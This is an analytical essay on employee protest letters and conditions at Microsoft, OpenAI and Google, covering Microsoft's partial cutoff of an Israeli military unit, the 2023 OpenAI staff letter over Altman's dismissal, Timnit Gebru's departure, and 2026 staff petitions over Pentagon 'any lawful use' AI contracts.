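In August, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported more specific allegations, which The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarizes. Since 2022, Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had reportedly used a separate area of Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, millions of them a day. Officers could replay and analyze the calls, and intelligence sources said the recordings had been used to prepare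 airstrikes. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what the unit planned to store.

Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft said that storing data from the mass surveillance of civilians would violate its standard terms, and it promised to publish the factual findings. The group called the review "nothing more than a stalling tactic", according to The Spokesman-Review.

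Police then arrested 18 people at an encampment in a headquarters plaza and, the following week, protesters who had occupied Smith's office. Smith said two of those in his office were employees. Microsoft fired four workers over the protests, bringing dismissals since October 2024 to at least nine. By then, more than 2,000 employees had signed the petition, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025). That is under 1% of the company, but about 20 times the number who had signed the ICE or HoloLens letters in their first days.

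### Which line had been crossed

On 25 September 2025 Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian* article, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

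Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He wrote that the company had held to this principle in every country for more than two decades. He said Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance with the terms, but did not explicitly say that the unit had broken them. He also told staff that the decision would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

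The employees objected to a customer, as the ICE signers had, whereas Microsoft objected to one use of its products by one part of that customer. Under the company's rule, Unit 8200 could keep any service it was not using for mass surveillance, and the rest of the military could keep all of its services.

| Staff demand | What Microsoft had done by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government | Disabled specified storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit; kept its other business with the ministry | Partly met |
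| Disclose all ties and have them independently audited | Hired a law firm to investigate one set of allegations; published a short summary | Partly met at most |
| Call publicly for a ceasefire | Expressed concern over the loss of civilian life in Israel and Gaza | Not met |
| Keep employees safe and uphold free speech | Added an anonymous channel for concerns; fired at least nine people over protests | Not met |

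The investors' filing reports at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Microsoft has not disclosed which services it suspended or which remain active, so it is unclear how small a part of the first demand it met. Access Now, a digital-rights group, has complained about this lack of disclosure.

Another rule in Microsoft's terms might have mattered more. In its May statement, the company said its terms prohibit using its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", or in ways that affect individuals and are forbidden by law. Read literally, the first part would bar any army from using Azure to plan an attack. Microsoft openly sells to armies, so it may intend the rule to cover only unlawful harm. In September Smith wrote about surveillance but did not address the reports that officers had used the recorded calls to prepare airstrikes,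 so staff don't know whether Microsoft thinks that use would have broken its terms.

By September the evidence had changed, but the rule on surveillance was the same as in May. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. If Microsoft's president needed a newspaper to find out what a customer was doing, an engineer working on Azure had little chance of finding out, which is a discouraging answer to the question in the JEDI letter.

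Privacy does not fully explain why the first review missed it. The second review did not open the customer's files either, yet its investigators found support for parts of the story in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did, however, know where to look from a newspaper article. The company's Israeli staff may also have been less than open with headquarters, a concern that Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, their *Guardian* article on the end of the investigation.

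An outside board like the one the HoloLens letter called for could have read the same records without waiting for a scandal. Covington also came from outside the company, but Microsoft chose the question it investigated, decided how to respond to its findings and controlled what the public learned.

Nasr, one of the fired organizers, credits the protests, telling KIRO 7 in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that the decision was "validation that direct action works". The order of events only partly supports him. Microsoft ordered the second review before the encampment and the sit-in, and gave the *Guardian* article as its reason. Whoever leaked the internal documents to the reporters may have done more than any of the protesters. Staff pressure more clearly helped bring about the first review, which found nothing. Still, the arrests in its president's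 office gave Microsoft good reason to finish the second review quickly.

The cut seems to have done little to stop the surveillance. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An Israeli official told CNN that the military's operational capabilities had not suffered, according to Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. Although the official had an obvious reason to say this, the plan to move the data makes the claim believable.

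### After the decision

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left after the company investigated the subsidiary's work with the defense ministry. Several other managers reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the business. EFF had just joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. It objected that the public should not have to infer the connection between the departure and the investigation.

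On 4 June Microsoft announced that the inquiry was over. Its five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, much of which describes the company's existing human rights program, reports that the factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, issue new guidance for employees who hold foreign security clearances, and check periodically whether its policies still fit when a project or a conflict changes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that Microsoft gave no dates for these steps and that the summary did not settle whether the surveillance data had been used to help choose targets.

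One of the new measures, a channel called Trusted Technology Review, lets employees report, anonymously if they wish, that the company may be developing or selling technology in breach of its policies. Microsoft says its rules against retaliation apply. The channel doesn't help engineers find out what customers are doing, and a Microsoft team decides what happens to each report. The investors also doubt that employees will use it freely after the dismissals. They cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft sought the FBI's help in tracking the protests and deleted some internal posts about them.

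The campaign continued in 2026, when protesters disrupted Microsoft's Build conference on 2 and 3 June. It was the third year in a row they had done so, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026). In August, organizers were still asking the company to cut all its ties with the Israeli military.

Shareholders have proposed a milder version of the audit. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, and 55 other investors want Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers, including armies, who misuse its technology to violate human rights. The same proposal won just over 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders are due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

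Israel's defense ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited by The Decoder. Its technology units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft mainly with desktop software. The staff demand covers Azure contracts and "partnerships", so employees could soon disagree about whether a desktop software license counts as a partnership.

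## The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday night, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Unlike the Google and Microsoft letters of 2018 and 2019, this one stated a penalty for refusal. It was signed by 97% of the staff, compared with about 6% for Google's Maven letter.

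The directors could dismiss Altman without asking investors because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit laboratory, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. Microsoft was by far the largest investor but had no seat on the board.

The four directors who voted for the dismissal were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Much of what the public knows about the next few days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on which account of the dismissal was correct.

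### From dismissal to settlement

- **16 November (Thursday):** The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman, as Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, recounts. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.
- **17 November:** The board told Altman at noon in California and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit within hours. The head of research and a handful of other researchers resigned that night, according to GeekWire.
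- **18 November:** Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ him.
- **19 November:** Altman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, but the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.
- **20 November:** The staff letter reached the board and the press. Sutskever signed it. Shear promised that an independent investigator would report on the dismissal within 30 days.
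- **21 November:** Altman and the directors agreed on a new board, and OpenAI announced his return late that night.
- **29 November:** OpenAI published the settled terms. Taylor (2023), the new chair, announced that he would step away once the transition was complete.

Most of the signatures came in on the Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500. The Decoder (2023) reported about 650 and then 730, citing employees' posts. By the end of the day there were 747, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* reported that the Associated Press could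 not confirm that every name belonged to an employee, though a company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter.

### What the signers committed themselves to

The signers say they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. After mentioning the jobs available there, they say they "will take this step imminently, unless" the board meets several conditions. Neowin reprints the whole letter.

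The letter's signers wrote that they "may choose to resign." Employees could already resign at any time, so a signer who stayed would not have broken a promise.

"We will take this step" is much stronger than the letter's earlier phrase, "may choose to resign." Depending on what "this step" refers to, the signers promised either to resign or only to decide whether to resign. The directors had to take the threat of resignation seriously, while a nervous employee could sign on the understanding that they were promising only to decide. This ambiguity probably made signatures easier to collect.

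The letter said the signers would act "imminently" but gave no date. The directors could infer that they had days rather than months, but the signers had no set time by which they had to leave or admit that they were staying. The Northlight engineers had set a noon deadline, so they would have had to decide by then.

"All current board members resign" is the strictest of the conditions. There were four directors, so three resignations would not satisfy it.

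The directors also had to appoint "two new lead independent directors" before they all left, since an empty board cannot appoint anyone. The signers were therefore relying on people they called incompetent to choose the successors. An independent director usually has no job at the company or significant business with it. The signers did not ask that the new directors know anything about AI safety.

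The names Bret Taylor and Will Hurd follow "such as" in the letter, so they are examples, and the board could have appointed two other people and still complied. Taylor was a former Salesforce executive, and Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

Finally, the signers required the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman, but did not say to which posts. Altman had been chief executive and a director, and Brockman had been president and chair of the board. Elsewhere in the letter the signers complained about Brockman's removal from the board, so they may also have wanted both men to return as directors.

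The letter did not specify who would judge whether its conditions had been met. None of those conditions concerned the reasons for the dismissal, although the signers complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations.

### The conditions and the result

| Condition | What happened in November 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All four directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left; D'Angelo stayed | Partly met |
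| Two new lead independent directors, "such as" Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined as chair, with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers; Hurd did not join | Met, if the names were only examples |
| Reinstate Altman | Returned as chief executive, without a board seat | Met as to his job |
| Reinstate Brockman | Returned to help run the company, without a board seat | Met as to his job |

The letter's condition for quitting was literally met, because D'Angelo, one of the four directors, stayed in office. Nobody carried out the threat. In Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee". He was including people who had quit and returned, since he also welcomed back three researchers. Altman regained a board seat in 2024, and D'Angelo was still a director in 2026.

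The signers appear to have had no vote on whether this was enough. Altman negotiated, and he consulted Microsoft. On 21 November he exchanged texts about possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and technology chief Kevin Scott. In an unredacted version of the thread described by GeekWire, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud during the Maven protest. Nadella testified that he objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

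That evening Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too risky. Altman answered that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this" and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" So Altman, whom the signers wanted reinstated, judged whether their conditions had been met well enough, and he asked Microsoft, their prospective employer, to agree.

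Microsoft had less formal power than the texts suggest. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Taylor's testimony that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. But those directors were negotiating with someone who checked each name with Microsoft first.

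Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The letter's conditions did not include such experience. Nadella said he had suggested mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

### Signers who had helped to remove Altman

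Sutskever was one of the four directors whose resignations the letter demanded, and he signed it. Taken literally, this meant he was threatening to quit as chief scientist unless all four, including himself, stepped down. He could have resigned his own seat on Monday morning, but The Irish Times reported that he signed without saying he would leave the board.

Sutskever had done more than anyone else to bring about Altman's dismissal. At the other directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), he said he had thought termination was the right response and had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

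Sutskever said at the trial that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A director can, without contradiction, believe that a chief executive deserved to be removed and still prefer having him back to losing nearly everyone else. But by signing, Sutskever also endorsed the letter's statement that the board was incapable of overseeing OpenAI, which went well beyond regretting the consequences of the removal.

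Murati was the letter's first signatory, and the signers complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive. Yet Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much she had influenced the decision to remove Altman. In her own deposition, Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman and said they were entirely about management.

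The signers had a fair complaint about the lack of written evidence, because the board had published almost nothing. But the first signer had supplied much of the evidence, and most of the other 746 could hardly have known that.

### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft gave the signers a larger outside option than any other group in this field had had, far exceeding the Google strike fund of 2018. The signers wrote that the company had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". By Saturday evening Microsoft had papers ready to file for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that hiring the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares, or an average of about $32 million each for 770 people.

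Nadella had his own reasons to be generous. He said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to Microsoft's competitors, and Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company. Marc Benioff of Salesforce also tried to recruit OpenAI researchers, publicly offering to match their pay.

Many signers did not want the Microsoft jobs. Wccftech, summarizing interviews by Business Insider, reports that a former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on the same interviews, adds that staff saw Microsoft as bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. The bluff could still work because the directors could not tell how many signers were bluffing. With a job guaranteed, even signers who disliked Microsoft could leave OpenAI.

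Staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end at the start of December, that no money had yet been paid, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

The share sale gave employees a reason to sign the letter, but also a reason not to carry out its threat. Employees about to sell shares ordinarily have a strong reason to keep quiet and stay, but this sale depended on Altman's return, so keeping quiet might have lost them the money too. Anyone who left for Microsoft, however, would have given up on the deal and trusted Microsoft to make up the loss. The payout also makes it hard to tell how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or belief in the mission. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his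 shares.

Investors wanted the same result as the signers but had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the directors. Others explored a lawsuit. Microsoft was willing to see Altman return to OpenAI but wanted the directors to resign and the company's governance to change.

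Some employees later said they had felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused, described such pressure in an account discussed in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on a later safety letter by OpenAI staff. He agreed that the board should go but objected that the November letter did not call for an independent replacement. That letter does ask for two "independent directors", so he may have wanted a firmer guarantee. Zvi also notes that a large share of those who did not sign had left within six months. They may have been pushed out, or may have already disliked the company's direction.

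Once 747 employees had signed, only 23 had not, few enough for colleagues to notice. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of willingness to resign than the first hundred. Mass support makes joining a threat safer, but it also makes staying out riskier, and the directors could not tell the committed signers from the cautious ones.

### The directors' side

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both directors had learned about ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. At the trial, Altman denied being dishonest and said that ChatGPT had been a research preview of existing technology.

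McCauley also testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." If the reports were right, many employees heard Altman's side before they signed. The directors are partly responsible for that, because their public statement was too vague to answer him. A few weeks later, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

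The signers' most damaging charge was that the board had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something to that effect, and had put it even more directly. The executives had just argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its purpose.

Toner's answer would be indefensible from the director of an ordinary company, but OpenAI's directors were responsible for a mission about AI's effects on humanity. In principle, closing a company could serve such a mission better than running one that nobody can oversee. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances of that kind, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

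This view of the mission made the directors hard to threaten. Early on Monday Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Microsoft's offer meant that staff who quit could have rebuilt their work together under Altman at a company with no nonprofit board, which the directors would probably have considered worse than having him back at OpenAI. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" on how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

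As an alternative, the directors had briefly considered merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Lopatto (2026) quotes Toner calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this and denied arranging the call with Anthropic. The talks soon ended, leaving the directors with Shear and hardly any staff.

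The directors had also weakened their own position by acting without letting Altman or Brockman give their side and without consulting Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He conceded that he had relied on second-hand information from Murati without checking it with the people concerned. Fortune (2024) reports that a law firm hired by the new board later found a fundamental breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, but concluded that nothing he had done required his removal. This finding is consistent with a dismissal that was lawful but unwise.

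### Did the letter bring Altman back?

On Sunday night the directors chose Shear over Altman, on Monday nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and on Tuesday night the directors gave way. This sequence suggests that the letter influenced them, but Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's change of sides came within hours of it, so the dates alone cannot separate the letter's effect from theirs.

Talks about Altman's return had also started before the letter. In texts exchanged overnight on Sunday, Altman told Murati that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement the other directors would accept. Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". His question shows that he knew about the letter in advance and was discussing when to use it, but not that he wrote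 it.

Murati seemed to be right at first. Late on Monday, with 747 names on the letter, the directors were still prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to a source quoted by The Irish Times. The final terms differed from the letter's, which also suggests that the directors did not simply give in to it. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation.

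Employees had threatened to resign before the letter was written. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit. Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were planning to leave en masse. The threat thus helped to produce the job offer, which then made the threat more believable.

Toner's testimony is the best evidence on this point because she was one of the people the signers were trying to pressure. She said that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She has some reason to emphasize Microsoft's power rather than the staff's convictions, but her account fits the texts and the timing.

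Altman probably would not have returned that week without the threat of mass resignation. Investors and Microsoft had been pressing the directors since Saturday but could not outvote them. The letter probably mattered less than the threat, but it showed how many employees backed the private warnings and let Sutskever change sides publicly. Murati thought his signature was important. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and when he asked whether it was real this time, she answered that Sutskever had signed.

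### Timnit Gebru's conditions, December 2020

Three years earlier, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, had set conditions for staying at the company and lost her job within days. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

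Gebru replied by email that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper, what exactly they had objected to, and how such decisions would be made in future. If Google could not agree to these conditions, she would work out a departure date after she returned from vacation.

On 2 December 2020 Google refused Timnit Gebru's conditions, said it accepted her resignation, and ended her employment at once. Google said it acted immediately for a separate reason: a message she had sent to an internal group for women and allies was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. In the message, Gebru criticized the company's treatment of minority staff and urged colleagues to stop putting effort into its diversity paperwork.

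Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, defended the company in an email to staff that he later published. He wrote that the paper was submitted for review only a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research. By his account, Gebru had demanded the identities of everyone consulted and said she would leave if she did not get them, and Google had respected her decision.

Gebru said Google had fired her. She wrote on Twitter that she had not resigned, but had asked for conditions and planned to discuss them when she got back. Members of her team publicly supported her account and disputed Dean's description of the review rules, arguing that Google often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition on her behalf.

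Gebru and Google agreed that she had linked her departure to the company's answer, but disagreed about whether offering to arrange a leaving date is already a resignation. Gebru has the better argument on timing, because even by Dean's account she had proposed to work out an end date, and Google instead made her departure immediate. Google also cited her conduct, which a company does not normally need to do when accepting a resignation. Google's best reply is that it had rejected her terms, so by her own words she was going to leave, and only the date was undecided.

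The OpenAI signers used similar words to Gebru's but risked much less. If their board had immediately accepted 747 resignations, it would have had about 23 employees left, and Microsoft had promised to hire those who left. Google could carry on without one researcher, even a prominent one, and it used her threat to end the dispute by treating her condition as a resignation. A week later, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized that the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company and promised to review it. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handled research reviews and employee departures, but Gebru did not get her job back.

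## Letters on Pentagon use of AI models, 2026

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and said they would stay until the company dropped the contract. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organizers' count. The organizers said some of those fired had only been bystanders, while Google said it had confirmed that each one took part in the disruption.

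Google kept the Project Nimbus contract. The digital-rights group EFF was still pressing the company about its part in Israeli surveillance of Gaza and the West Bank in a September 2024 letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus*. Employees who considered occupying another office now knew they would probably be fired.

On 4 February 2025, ten months after the sit-ins, Google also removed its written bans on AI for weapons and surveillance, which staff had won through the Maven protest in 2018. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the accompanying blog post. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A letter published by Senator Markey's office complained that the post barely mentioned the removal, and came closest to doing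 so with a promise to "pursue AI responsibly".

The 2018 bans were narrow, but an employee could check a proposed contract against them. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, recounts that Hassabis told staff the principles "haven't changed" and that Google still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Employees cannot show that management has broken such a rule, because management itself judges whether the benefits are large enough.

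### The Pentagon's demand

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policies forbid it. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the military must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

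Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already worked on the military's classified networks, and was the first frontier AI company to do so. It refused to give up two exceptions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained them on 26 February:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population.
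- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are too unreliable for this and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

People on all sides called both exceptions red lines, but strictly speaking, only the first describes a use that must never be allowed. Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons, the second exception, might one day be critical to national defense, and he offered to help make the technology reliable enough.

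The first exception also shows why the word "lawful" worried so many employees. An agency could buy a year of phone-location data and ask a model to list everyone who attended a protest, along with their workplaces and friends. An "any lawful use" clause would permit this if no law forbids the purchase or the analysis. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a presidential memorandum of 6 June later banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of US citizens. That wording does not restrict lawful surveillance.

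The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree to its request. It threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry. This ultimatum had a demand, a deadline and stated consequences, while most staff letters in this field have lacked at least one of these. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by Common Dreams, called the request simple common sense and said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

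Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first two threats. It had never before applied the label to an American company. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label legally covered only the use of Claude within military contracts, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". At the end of April the military was still using Anthropic's models while the case continued, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even so, any other company whose staff asked it to refuse the Pentagon could now see how the government might respond.

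### Three staff texts

Employees at Google and OpenAI began organizing before the Friday deadline, and Google employees wrote again in April. None of the three texts is known to contain a threat, so all three were petitions.

| | Petition to Jeff Dean | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Letter to Sundar Pichai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late February 2026 | Late February 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Addressed to | Google's chief scientist | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | Google's chief executive |
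| What it would rule out | Surveillance of American citizens; autonomous weapons without human oversight | Domestic mass surveillance; killing by AI without human oversight | All classified work |
| Signers | Over 100 in the press, about 250 by the organizer's count | Almost 1,000 | Over 600, later about 1,000 |

Turner wrote the petition to Dean, and a few friends helped collect signatures. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, citing *The New York Times*, put the number of signers at more than 100, while Turner says about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. Both figures could be right if the reporters saw an early version. Dean was a natural choice because he helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and had already written on X that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment".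 Turner later regretted limiting the surveillance demand to Americans. That limit matched Anthropic's, but it offered no protection to people elsewhere, including DeepMind's staff in London.

"We Will Not Be Divided" addressed a problem that staff at one company could not solve alone. The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, believed the Pentagon was pressuring Google and OpenAI by using each company's fear that the other would give in. If Google refused alone, it would lose business to OpenAI and might be punished as Anthropic was. If both refused, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives, and punishing all of its best suppliers would hurt the military too. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the letter says the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

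Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported just over 200 signatures on the Thursday evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost 1,000. Most signers worked at Google.

The letter resembled a conditional pledge, but the signers did not promise to do anything once enough colleagues had joined. They showed one another where the staff stood, which is useful to organizers but does little to predict what executives will do. Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to classified work that week, so a joint refusal by Google and OpenAI would not have left the Pentagon without a supplier. The letter asked the two companies to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which assumed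 that they were already refusing. That Friday, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks.

Unions and worker groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft published a parallel letter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that they wanted executives to reject the Pentagon's terms and tell workers about contracts with immigration agencies.

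By April, Google was negotiating a classified deal of its own. On April 27, more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai, and CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work* quotes their request to "refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads". More than 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees, so about 0.3% signed, compared with about 6% of Google's staff for the Maven letter. The share within DeepMind was certainly higher.

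The signers warned that the wrong decision would cause "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation. Neither this warning nor the similar one in the Maven letter committed anyone to leaving.

### Why the April letter asked for more

In February, staff wanted two uses banned. In April they wanted Google to turn down a whole class of work, most of which has nothing to do with either use. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

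1. A ban on a use works only if someone can see the use. On its ordinary cloud service, Google can in principle scan the requests that customers send to a model, or at least investigate a complaint.
2. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet and from Google's own systems. As The Next Web explains, the company would not see what users asked Gemini, what it answered, or what they decided as a result.
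3. The Pentagon could therefore break a ban without Google finding out. Google could not rely on technical blocks either, because, according to the organizers, Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.
4. Google does control whether it supplies Gemini to those networks in the first place. Refusing to supply it is the one condition that Google can keep by itself.

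News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes the letter's conclusion that unless Google refuses this work, "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

The demands that Gemini not be used for mass surveillance and that Google not do classified work are both category conditions, but the second is easier to check because it only requires knowing that a contract exists. Checking the first requires access to military secrets and a definition of "mass". The Polaroid workers' demand that the company leave South Africa was also easy to check.

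The broader condition would also stop analysts from using Gemini on classified systems to translate foreign documents, plan supplies or look for weaknesses in the military's own networks. It goes well beyond Anthropic's position, since Anthropic had sought classified work and wanted to keep it. An organizer told AFP that Google should reject such work "entirely for now", which suggests that the signers would accept some of it once outsiders could monitor it. But they did not say what monitoring would be enough, or who would decide. Turner thought this was the wrong limit but signed because he preferred it to having none.

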